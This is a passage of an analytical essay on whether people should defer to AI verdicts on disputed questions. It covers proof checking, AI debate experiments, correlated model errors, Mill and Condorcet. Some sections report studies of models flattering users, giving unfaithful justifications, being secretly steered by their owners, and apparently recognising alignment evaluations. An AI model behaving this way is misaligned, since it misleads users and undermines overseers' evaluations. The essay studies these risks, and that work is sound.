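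As Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, the hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case, needing at least about 2ᶜⁿ steps for *n* variables and some fixed *c* above zero. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presented one the next day that an internal Claude model had discovered. The exponent o(n) grows more slowly than *n*, so no fixed *c* works. Computer scientists had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard, and those arguments relied on an assumption now known to be false.

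The other result is about how quickly a computer can multiply two large tables of numbers. Many researchers expected the best method for *n*-by-*n* tables to take about n² steps. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4 rather than 2, so the best method takes about n^2.25 steps (Andreas Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, 2026).

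Both companies checked their work with Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. A Lean proof spells out every step, and a program confirms that each one follows from the axioms and the steps before it. Scientific American wrote that this kind of certification "all but guarantees" the correctness of another OpenAI proof, about the equations of fluid flow.

A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what it is supposed to mean, because Lean would also accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider did this for OpenAI's 3-SAT result and found that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, with a somewhat weaker bound that is still enough to refute the hypothesis. He also calculated that the algorithm behind the paper's main theorem tries every combination unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables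 and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Nobody can therefore confirm the result by running the program and timing it, so the only evidence is the proof, which is sufficient.

Accepting these results takes little deference to the AI, because the proofs would be just as good if a liar had written them. Most people can't read Lean and have to trust specialists like Szeider, but only on a narrow point that other specialists can check. Checking the proofs doesn't show that anyone understands them.

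These successes are weak evidence about how reliable AI is on questions that have no such check. A developer with a proof checker can discard every failed attempt, so the published results could all be correct even if the model were usually wrong. Developers have no such tool for filtering out wrong answers about the minimum wage.

A proof also needs premises that everyone accepts, and the minimum wage dispute is largely about the premises. Lean could confirm that −0.13 is the median of the 72 estimates Dube and Zipperer collected, but it couldn't settle whether they were right to leave out studies that didn't measure pay, or whether researchers should count jobs per resident. Other economists can check parts of an AI's verdict by rerunning the calculations and seeing whether different choices change the answer, but they still have to judge which choices are best.

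### Letting AI systems argue

One proposal for judging an AI system that knows more than its judge is to have two AI systems argue for opposite answers. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose, so even a poorly informed judge will usually choose the correct answer.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested whether a debate between AI models helps judges who know less than the debaters choose the right answer. The questions were about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters could quote from the story, and a tool confirmed which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right one of two answers 60% of the time without help and 88% of the time after a debate. AI judges improved from 48% to 76%.

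Khan and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. More persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, and more persuasive consultants made the judges less accurate. However, the answers were all in the text, and the researchers used only questions that every careful reader had answered correctly, so none of the questions was really in dispute.

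*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on questions closer to real disputes. Sixty-eight people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, judged questions such as whether cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks. Both groups became about seven points more accurate after debates. People with mainstream views were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For sceptics the difference was 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant.

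*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half started with a false general belief about their topic. They then read short arguments by Claude Opus 4.5.

| Accuracy of human judges | After a debate | After one AI argued for an assigned answer |
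| --- | --- | --- |
| Khan and colleagues | 88% (60% without help) | 78% (60% without help) |
| Rahman and colleagues | 70.1% (63.2% before) | 60.0% (61.4% before) |
| Carro and colleagues | 57.6% (41.3% before) | 48.8% (51.3% before) |

Debate beat consultancy each time, but its results got worse as the experiments moved away from questions whose answers were in a text. In the newest experiment, people's final accuracy was only a little above the 50% expected from guessing. Combining several people's judgements helped. When Carro and colleagues had small groups vote, with each vote weighted by the person's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Having people discuss the debate with each other added nothing.

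AI judges gained less from debate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Panels of three copies of the same model also tended to go along with the majority. A judge who disagreed with the other two gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time but a wrong one only 17.7% of the time. Here too, several AI opinions may be worth little more than one.

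Elasky and colleagues studied what makes debate work, using programming and logic problems. One model proposed a solution, another criticised it, and a weaker model judged. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections rather than just noting them. A single critique brought most of the benefit. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but the finding makes sense. Telling a reader that Dube's comparison counts jobs per resident helps her if she can confirm it in the study.

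*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two AI advisers work through their disagreement together instead of debating it. The weakest AI judges did 6.3% better with this format than with debate, while stronger judges did slightly worse.

None of these experiments shows that debate would work on the minimum wage. To count how often the judges were right, the researchers had to choose questions that had an answer key. Rahman and colleagues used labels that experts had checked against scientific papers. Carro and colleagues wrote their own true and false statements, which no specialists verified. The consultants are also a poor stand-in for a reliable AI, because the researchers made them argue for the wrong answer half the time. A person who accepted every verdict of an honest AI that was right 95% of the time would beat every human score in the table.

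### Judging the reasoning instead of the answer

Marchal and colleagues consider what to do if AI comes to know more than people in some important area. Evaluators could no longer judge whether its answers were correct, so they would have to assess whether the reasoning behind them was plausible, consistent and testable.

One proposal is that AI systems should make falsifiable claims, meaning claims that people could show to be wrong. On request, an AI would set out the evidence and tools it used, how it decided which sources to accept, and how it weighed conflicting findings. It would also name the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold. Proponents compare this to the methods section of a scientific paper.

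An AI that gives an 80% chance of small job losses from a higher minimum wage could say that it relies mainly on comparisons between states, and that it gives less weight to studies of teenagers because most low-paid workers are adults. It could add that it would lower that estimate to 50% if the next five states to raise their minimum wage lost more than 2% of their restaurant jobs relative to similar states. A critic could dispute the weighting straight away. Part of the disputed question would also become a forecast that anyone could check against the five states' job figures a few years later, although people could still argue about which states are similar.

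Good reasoning does not prove that an answer is right, though. Dube and his critics both publish testable work with consistent arguments, and at least one side is wrong about the size of the effect. A model's account of its reasoning also may not describe how it reached its answer, as Marchal and colleagues acknowledge. Models sometimes settle on an answer and then produce a plausible justification for it. A critic can still check whether the justification holds up, but might be testing reasons that had no influence on the answer.

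### Knowing the answer and reporting it

An AI that can find the truth may still say something else. Here, an AI "knows" an answer if it would reliably give that answer when trying to be as accurate as possible.

Debate experiments show how easily an AI can be made to argue for something false. Carro and colleagues instructed the same model to defend true statements in some sessions and false ones in others, and it did both. Rahman and colleagues had some consultants argue for a false claim to people who had started with the right answer, and only 49.3% of those people still had the right answer afterwards. The researchers did this openly and for good reasons, but a company or government could give its chatbot similar instructions without telling users.

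An AI may also slant its answers without being told to. Marchal and colleagues warn that personalised systems may flatter people by confirming what they already believe. Training on human ratings could encourage this, because raters may prefer answers they agree with. Training a model to stay neutral also teaches it to withhold even well-supported verdicts.

A user can catch some slanted answers by asking the same question while posing as different people. If an AI tells a union organiser that the chance of small job losses is 80% and tells a restaurant owner that it is 50%, it can't be giving both its best estimate. This test won't reveal a slant if the AI's owner slants every answer the same way.

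Special

ist testers also find AI systems hard to assess. In October 2026 METR, which evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's case that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intends. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in 96% of cases, an early version of one Anthropic model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use.

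Both organisations were looking for dangerous behaviour, not slanted answers about economics, which could be harder to detect. To show that an AI was misreporting its conclusion about the minimum wage, a tester would have to find out what it had actually concluded without relying on the AI's own answer.

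## The argument from fallibility

The first premise of the argument from fallibility is that an AI's verdict on a disputed question may be wrong, however reliable AI becomes. This is true, but it is also true of the economists who disagree about the minimum wage and of a reader who weighs their studies for herself. Doctors are right to give diagnoses even though they may be mistaken, so the possibility of error alone is not enough reason to withhold a conclusion.

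In *On Liberty* (1859), his defence of open discussion, John Stuart Mill accepts that people must act on opinions that might be wrong, as long as everyone else is free to contradict them. The possibility that an AI is wrong is therefore not enough to show that it should stay neutral. The argument also has to show that people would make fewer mistakes, or correct them sooner, if the AI withheld its verdict.

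### Comparing the AI with its readers

The second premise is that a verdict spreads the AI's errors to the people who rely on it. That is also true, but a verdict spreads right answers in the same way. Suppose the AI's verdicts on some class of questions are right with frequency *a*, and people who read only a balanced account reach the right answer with frequency *h*. If a share *c* of people adopt whatever verdict they get, stating verdicts changes the share of people with the right answer by

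c × (a − h)

If an AI is right 95% of the time, people are right 55% of the time on their own, and half of them adopt the AI's verdict, then 20 more people in every hundred will be right than without it. If the AI is right only 50% of the time, two or three fewer will be. The number of people who trust the AI affects how much difference the verdict makes, but whether it helps or harms depends only on whether the AI is more reliable than its readers.

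In the debate experiments by Carro and Rahman and their colleagues, people were right about 58% and 70% of the time after reading both sides, which gives a rough idea of *h*. An AI could be wrong fairly often and still do better.

The formula assumes that people are as likely to adopt a wrong verdict as a right one. They might adopt wrong verdicts less often if the AI's mistakes tend to look odd. Or they might accept only the verdicts that match what they already think, in which case the AI changes nobody's mind. An AI that is more reliable on average can also know less than the reader about a particular case. For example, a restaurant owner probably knows better than any AI how many of her staff she would dismiss if the minimum wage rose.

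The possibility that an AI is wrong is a reason for it to stay neutral only if people would be right at least as often without its verdict. If the AI is more reliable than they are, comparing error rates favours giving the verdict. However, this comparison is only with individuals, and it leaves out how long errors last. A group can be right more often than its members, and a rare error can do more harm than a common one if nobody corrects it.

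### When many people judge separately

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published a theorem about majority votes. Suppose an odd number of people, *n*, each answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, so that one person's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. The probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

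where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of *n*. If *p* is above one half, P climbs towards 1 as the group grows. If *p* is below one half, P falls towards 0, and a larger group does worse.

Suppose 1,001 people are each right 55% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 99.9% of the time, more often than an AI that is right 95% of the time. If they all adopted the AI's verdict instead, the group would be wrong on 5% of questions rather than about 0.1%.

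Independence does nearly all the work here. If each pair of judges has errors with a correlation of ρ, then *n* judges carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, the 1,001 people count as roughly ten:

| Number of people, each right 55% of the time | Majority right if errors are independent | Number they count as if errors have a correlation of 0.1 | Majority right in that case |
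| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | 63% | 5.5 | 59% |
| 101 | 84% | 9.2 | 62% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 9.9 | 62% |

Adding a million more people would hardly help, because with a correlation of 0.1, a group of any size counts as at most ten independent people. Even a correlation of about 0.003 is enough to make the majority of 1,001 people no better than the AI.

Real people's errors are much more alike than that. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual correlation between the errors of people who forecast the same events. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimates that ten people judging how sentences relate to one another count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, which implies a correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16. This isn't surprising, since people read the same newspapers and learn from the same textbooks.

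A group of more capable people can still beat the AI when their judgements are somewhat correlated. If each of the 1,001 were right 80% of the time, with a correlation of 0.1, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. The case for independent judgement is therefore much stronger for a large body of labour economists than for the general public.

Whatever the group does, each member is more likely to be right if she adopts the AI's verdict. In the independent case, about 450 of the 1,001 people are wrong on a typical question even though the majority is right. They benefit from the majority's accuracy only if somebody counts the votes and they accept the result, which is also deference.

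Copying the AI can be good for each person but bad for the group. Suppose the 1,001 people judge independently, except for 200 who copy the AI. When the AI is wrong, the right answer needs 501 votes from the other 801 people, which almost never happens if each is right 55% of the time. The majority is therefore right only when the AI is, or 95% of the time, compared with 99.9% when nobody copies. If only 100 people copy, the majority is right about 97% of the time.

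It doesn't follow that the AI should give everyone a balanced account. If all 1,001 people read the same account, their errors will probably be correlated. An account that left out the problem with counting jobs per resident, for example, would push most of its readers the same way on the minimum wage. The theorem is an argument against many people relying on one source, whether or not that source states a verdict.

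### Whether different AI systems make different mistakes

Asking several AI systems instead of one would help a good deal if they made different mistakes, but researchers have repeatedly found that they make many of the same ones.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, a larger share of their remaining errors may therefore be the same.

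Kohli had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine together gave about as much information as two independent models. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The majority answer was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

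*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested how well models pick the better of two answers. The three strongest models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, were each right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in rough numerical estimates, where 30 estimates from different small models were worth fewer than two independent ones.

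Spiro compared errors on 568 forecasting questions that had since been settled and found a correlation of 0.77, the highest of these results. The method inflates this figure because a surprising outcome makes all sensible forecasters err in the same direction, even if they have nothing in common. He also used models that are now old, such as GPT-4o.

| Task | Who answered | Average correlation of errors | Number they count as |
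| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picking the better answer (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 leading models | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| The same | 5 smaller open models | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| How two sentences relate (Kohli) | 9 models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Numerical estimates (*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*) | 30 estimates from small models | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Forecasts (Spiro) | 3 older models | 0.77 | 1.2 |

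An average correlation can understate the problem. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, which was more than twice the share predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. No method of voting or choosing among the models' answers could therefore be right more than 94.8% of the time on this set. Because 17 is a small number, the true share of problems that all the models fail could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

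A majority vote can also reject a correct answer that one of the models gave. For 98.4% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of the 15 models was right. The majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, because models that erred tended to give the same wrong answer.

Choosing models for their differences helps a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares groups of models selected for diversity with equally capable groups. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, such as 3.2 per hundred instead of 4.6 on one. On the benchmark with the largest reduction in wrong answers, they also gave slightly fewer right ones, because they left more questions unanswered.

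None of this shows that people should prefer a more diverse source to a more accurate one. Hossain and colleagues had five smaller models and three leading models judge the same 400 pairs of answers. The smaller models were equivalent to twice as many independent judges as the leading models, but their majority was right only 70.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the leading models.

All of these tests also had an answer key, unlike the minimum wage dispute, although Kohli's key was only the majority opinion of 100 people. The correlation on disputed questions could be lower than in these tests, or higher if most of the text that models learn from favors one side.

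### Errors that last

How much harm an error does depends partly on how long people go on believing it. As a second illustration, suppose one source is wrong on 10% of questions, and people take four years on average to discover each error. Another source is wrong on only 2%, but its errors last 20 years. If the same number of people follow each source, the years of error per question come to

0.10 × 4 = 0.4 and 0.02 × 20 = 0.4

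The second source is right far more often, yet people who rely on it spend just as much time believing false things. An AI that makes a fifth as many errors as people do loses its advantage if each error lasts five times as long.

A more reliable source's errors may last longer. Suppose a labour economist is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and her errors are independent of the AI's. If the AI is right 90% of the time, she is right in about 31% of their disagreements. If the AI is right 98% of the time, she is right in fewer than 8%. People would then have good reason to ignore her objections, including the few that are correct. They might also lose the skill to recognise the correct ones.

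AI systems could also perpetuate an error by repeating it to one another. Marchal and colleagues imagine an AI that finds a fictional story on social media about a company's coming collapse and reports it as news, and other AI systems that absorb and repeat the report. They warn more generally of "monocultures" that favour particular ways of gathering information and weighing evidence. On the minimum wage, for example, every chatbot might rely on comparisons between states, and researchers who used other methods might struggle to get attention for their work.

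Some experimental evidence supports this worry. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) divided a fixed body of text among different numbers of language models and then trained the models on their own output for ten rounds. In the long run, performance deteriorated more slowly when the text was spread over several models than when one model had all of it. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) describes knowledge collapse as the narrowing of human knowledge to a smaller set of ideas because people rely on language models. Hodel and West's experiment is only indirect evidence of that, because real developers also train on new human writing, and because it measured how well models performed rather than how long people held a false belief.

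Spiro suggests that AI could preserve mistakes that people already make. Before ChatGPT appeared, human forecasters overestimated the chance of events in some subjects more than in others, and the models he later tested showed much the same pattern. Someone who asks an AI to check a biased hunch may have it confirmed and stop looking. But the comparison covers only five subjects, so the resemblance could be partly coincidence. Spiro also looked for signs that ChatGPT's release had pulled human forecasts towards the models' errors and found none, although his test would have missed a small effect.

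AI may just as well help people correct errors sooner. Erdős's 1946 conjecture stood for 80 years until an AI disproved it. An AI could rerun Dube's comparison with different ways of counting jobs in an afternoon, while an economist might need weeks. When a developer finds an error in a chatbot's answers, one update can correct it for every user, whereas an error in a textbook may remain for as long as people keep the book.

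If these advantages cut the life of the AI's errors from 20 years to two, the total in the illustration would fall from 0.4 years of error per question to 0.04. It is too early to know how long AI errors will last, because ChatGPT has been available for only four years and nobody could yet have observed a chatbot error that lasted 20. The answer probably depends largely on whether the question has an answer key that will eventually expose a mistake.

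### Mill's four grounds for open discussion

Mill's own argument is broader than the argument from fallibility. In the second chapter of *On Liberty*, he gives four reasons not to suppress an opinion that contradicts the accepted one, and only two of them depend on the accepted opinion being wrong or incomplete.

| Mill's reason | What it assumes about the accepted opinion | Effect of a more reliable AI |
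| --- | --- | --- |
| The suppressed opinion may be true | It may be false | Weakens the reason |
| The suppressed opinion may contain part of the truth | It may be incomplete | Weakens the reason somewhat |
| People who never hear an opinion challenged hold it as a prejudice, with little grasp of the grounds for it | Nothing; it may be wholly true | None directly |
| The opinion gradually loses its meaning and stops affecting how people live | Nothing; it may be wholly true | None directly |

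Mill thought that on most subjects rival opinions each contain part of the truth. A test of reliability can miss this. Suppose that a moderate rise in the minimum wage eliminates few jobs across the country but many in small towns with struggling restaurants. An AI that answers "few jobs" would be marked correct on a yes-or-no test, yet it would omit the small-town losses that the other side had noticed. Detailed verdicts can include such exceptions, but somebody has to look for them first, and people are less likely to look if they think the question is settled.

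Mill's other two reasons apply even when the prevailing opinion is true. He thought that someone who can't answer the objections to a true belief doesn't really know it. He made an exception for mathematics, where he believed all the argument is on one side. On disputed questions, finding the truth requires weighing conflicting reasons, so a person who has heard only the conclusion has missed what supports it. An AI that was always right could still leave its users in this position.

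Mill expected the number of settled questions to grow as people learned more, and considered this both inevitable and indispensable. But he regretted losing the practice that comes from defending a belief against real opponents. He wanted teachers to find a substitute, and gave Socrates' method of questioning as an example. A chatbot could act as the opponent on request. Mill might have had doubts about this, since he also wrote that people should hear arguments from those who actually believe them.

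### Stating a verdict without silencing anyone

Mill was writing about suppressing opinions, and an AI that gives its verdict on the minimum wage doesn't suppress any. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez can still publish, and the AI can summarise their evidence in the same reply. Mill defined assuming infallibility as deciding a question for other people without letting them hear the other side, and he distinguished this from being sure of a doctrine.

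This is a good reply, and it shows that *On Liberty* gives little support to epistemic neutrality as such. Mill wanted public debate among people who held firm opinions and defended them as well as they could. He was even wary of teachers who present an opponent's case in their own words, and a chatbot that gives a balanced account restates both sides' cases in its own words.

Still, discussion can die out without anyone forbidding it. Mill noticed that teachers and learners both stop paying attention once a doctrine has no opponents left. If hundreds of millions of people get the same verdict from a source that is usually right, fewer of them may read the dissenters, and funders may see little point in another study. The damage would come from everyone relying on the same few systems, whose errors are largely shared, rather than from any single answer.

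How the AI states its verdict makes some difference. Dissenters can more easily see what to examine if it reports an 80% chance that job losses are small, and names the reanalysis that keeps the figure from being higher, than if it states flatly that job losses are small. But people with the money, data and motive to keep studying the question do more to keep it open than either phrasing does.

### AI as a fact-checker

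The case is different when an AI controls what other people read. Social media companies can use AI to label posts as false, show them to fewer people or delete them. Williams (2026), in *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?*, applies Mill's argument to this practice. Without some independent access to the truth, he argues, developers can't establish which posts are misinformation or whether their method of identifying it is reliable, because they would need to know each to establish the other.

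Developers could test an AI's answers against expert consensus, but Williams doubts that this solves the problem. The most stable consensuses, such as that the sun is a star, tend to be on the easiest questions. Agreeing with experts on those doesn't show that an AI can be trusted on questions that divide the public.

He also applies Mill's argument to free debate itself, which is fallible too. A persuasive minority can talk the majority out of a true belief, and a mistaken majority can use debate to find cleverer excuses for staying wrong. When a debate ends in agreement, people can't easily tell whether it has led them to the truth. This concession means that the Millian case also has to be comparative, because pointing out that AI is fallible isn't enough if the alternative is fallible as well.

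Williams proposes relying on many competing intermediaries, such as newspapers, podcasts and campaign groups, that carry information from experts to the public and criticise one another. An AI could be one of them but should not be the arbiter. He claims that human intermediaries are "not obviously worse" than AI ones and may be better, because they know their audiences and can explain why a false claim appealed to them.

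The claim about explaining things to an audience is plausible. The claim about overall performance needs evidence that Williams doesn't provide, and it could become less true as AI improves. He also admits that dishonest intermediaries can copy whatever honest ones do to win trust, and thinks there is usually no neutral way to tell them apart. A published record of forecasts that came true would be one way to do so, at least on questions that events eventually settle. It would partly break his circle, because the outcomes don't depend on the fact-checker's opinion.

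His argument is strongest against AI that deletes or hides posts. Such a system can remove the evidence that would expose its mistakes, so those mistakes may last a long time. A chatbot that gives a verdict when asked is closer to the competing intermediaries he favours. But it would no longer be one among many if the journalists and podcasters who were supposed to contradict it had all consulted it first.

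### When the argument fails, weakens or survives

The argument fails when someone wants an answer for her own use, the AI has a better record than she does on that kind of question, and events will expose its mistakes. For example, she might ask how many people California's restaurants will employ next year. Refusing to give her a forecast would leave her more likely to be wrong without helping anyone else get it right.

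The argument is weaker than it looks, but doesn't fail, when the question is whether the minimum wage reduces employment. Nobody can show that an AI is more reliable than economists on this question, and its owner might have steered its answer. But most people who ask a chatbot aren't economists, and they might be right only 60% or 70% of the time after reading a balanced account. If so, an honest AI has to be more reliable than they are, not more reliable than economists, to justify giving its own answer. Even then, if the AI is wrong, the error could be widespread and hard to discover.

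The argument still holds when a group of capable people combine judgements they formed separately. A panel of economists asked to estimate the effect of a $20 minimum wage could lose much of its value if every member consulted the same AI beforehand. The argument also holds when an AI's errors would last so much longer than people's that this outweighs its lower error rate, and when the AI decides what its critics can publish.

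Neutrality towards everyone is a poor remedy in each of these cases. Giving a restaurant owner a balanced account instead of a verdict, for example, doesn't make the panel any more independent. For that, panel members need to write down their own verdicts before they see the AI's. Guarding against long-lasting errors requires researchers to keep testing the AI's conclusions by methods that don't depend on it, and preventing censorship requires limits on what an AI may remove.

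## Whether people should believe what a more reliable AI concludes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a short argument for believing a machine that knows better than we do. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he considers an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field, and proposes what he calls the principle of epistemic deference:

1. On most topics, a superintelligence's beliefs are probably more likely to be true than ours.
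2. If a source's beliefs on a topic are more likely to be true than ours, we should defer to it on that topic.
3. So we should defer to the superintelligence whenever we can.

Bostrom does not state the middle step of the argument. He was discussing which values people should give a superintelligence, and thought they might do better to let it do part of the choosing than to rely on their own confused ideas. But the argument also applies to much narrower systems. If an AI is more reliable than a reader about labour markets, she has a reason to defer to it on that subject, even if it is unreliable on everything else.

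The argument doesn't settle how completely she should defer. She could adopt the AI's answer outright, which philosophers call preemption, or she could treat it as one strong reason and weigh it against her own, which they call the total evidence view.

### The case for replacing one's own reasons

The case for preemption comes from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. According to his normal justification thesis, one person normally has authority over another if the second would act more in line with the reasons that already apply to her by following the first's instructions than by deciding for herself. For example, if a hiker who wants to get down a mountain safely is more likely to do so by following a guide than by planning her own route, the guide has authority over her route. Raz makes an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well.

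Linda Zagzebski extended this idea from action to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). On her account, I should treat someone as an authority if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by trying to work it out myself. The authority's belief then replaces my own reasons on the question instead of being added to them. If a patient thinks her rash is an allergy but a good dermatologist tells her it is eczema, she shouldn't count her own theory as a reason to doubt the diagnosis.

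Raz's track-record argument is that I should defer to the dermatologist completely, rather than just give their opinion a lot of extra weight. Suppose I always make up my own mind first and then add some weight to the authority's view. When the added weight changes my mind, I do as well as the authority. When it doesn't, I still contradict the authority and go on making mistakes at my old, higher rate. I therefore match the authority's record only if I give my own view no weight at all. Lange calls the same policy towards machines "AI preemptionism", and thinks it is especially appealing because some AI systems are so accurate.

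### What it costs to override the AI

Consider an AI that is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions and a reader who is right on 70%, with independent errors. Out of 1,000 questions, they would do as follows:

| | Reader right | Reader wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI right | 665 | 285 |
| AI wrong | 35 | 15 |

The reader and the AI disagree on 320 of 1,000 questions, and the AI is right on 285 of those, or 89%. If the reader always follows the AI, her accuracy is 95%. If she overrides it in a random fifth of their disagreements, she rejects 57 right answers and corrects seven wrong ones, so her accuracy falls to 90%. If she overrides it every time they disagree, her accuracy is 70%, the same as without the AI.

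The result depends very little on the assumption of independence. Even if she were right on all 50 questions the AI gets wrong, she would still be wrong on 300 that it gets right, so the AI would be right in 86% of their disagreements.

Overriding the AI helps only if she can pick out its mistakes. If she overrides it on 20 of the 35 questions that only she gets right, and on ten of the 285 that only the AI gets right, her accuracy rises to 96%. To gain anything, she has to be more than eight times as likely to override the AI when only she is right as when only the AI is right.

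A calibrated AI helps a reader decide whether to believe it by stating a probability for each answer. An AI that is right 95% of the time overall may be only 60% sure about a particular question. If the reader independently reaches the opposite answer, and is right 70% of the time on similar questions, her answer has a 61% chance of being correct and she should keep it. If the AI is 80% sure that a higher minimum wage eliminates few jobs, and the same reader disagrees, she should accept the AI's answer, but with only 63% confidence. In practice, few readers have an independent opinion about the minimum wage. Most rely on some of the same studies as the AI, and a reader who lowered her confidence in its answer because of a study it had already considered would be counting that study twice.

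These numbers also show a gap in the track-record argument. Raz considers only which answer to accept. He is right that our reader should never overrule an AI that is 95% sure, but her own opinion can still help her judge how confident to be. When she independently agrees with the AI, their shared answer is right 98% of the time, compared with 89% for the AI's answer when she disagrees. Under preemption, she would be 95% confident in both cases. Using 98% and 89% instead lowers her average Brier score from 0.0475 to 0.0458, so the total evidence view does slightly better.

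The philosopher Arnon Keren has suggested suspending judgement on some of the questions where the two disagree. A reader who did this whenever they disagreed would believe something false on 15 questions in 1,000, compared with the AI's 50, but would have no answer to 320. If suspending judgement means giving each side a 50% probability, her Brier score would be about 0.095, nearly twice as bad as if she had deferred to the AI.

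### Broken legs

The psychologist Paul Meehl described the best kind of reason for overriding a prediction in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A formula predicts that a certain professor will go to the cinema on Friday. Somebody who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. The injury is easy to verify, it almost settles whether he will go, and the formula didn't include it.

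Meehl worried that people see broken-leg cases too often. Psychologists and doctors often believe they have noticed something special about a case, and usually they would do better to trust the formula. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) combined 136 studies that compared experts' judgements with statistical rules on matters such as diagnoses and how well patients would respond to treatment. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better than the experts in a third to almost half of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the experts did substantially better in only 6–16%. Many studies found little difference. The experts' experience didn't change the pattern much.

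On the minimum wage, a broken leg might be the knowledge that a hurricane closed half of one state's restaurants in the month its minimum wage rose. A feeling that the AI is too optimistic about jobs doesn't qualify. Unlike with Meehl's formula, a user can tell a modern chatbot about the hurricane and ask for a new estimate. This is usually better than adjusting the estimate herself, since she may not know how much the hurricane should change it. But an AI that flatters its users may change its answer just because she seems to want a different one.

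### How people do when they have the last word

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collects 106 experiments that measured how well people alone, an AI alone, and the two together performed. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

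Which of the two was better alone made a large difference. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54. One group of researchers used the same design with the same pool of participants for several tasks, including these:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People advised by the AI |
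| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If people and the AI had made errors independently, at least one of them would have been right on about 95% of the birds and 88% of the reviews. People who knew birds got most of the benefit available from the AI's advice. People judging the reviews did little better than guessing, and would have been more accurate if they had accepted every answer the AI gave. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That fits these results, although the meta-analysis didn't test it directly.

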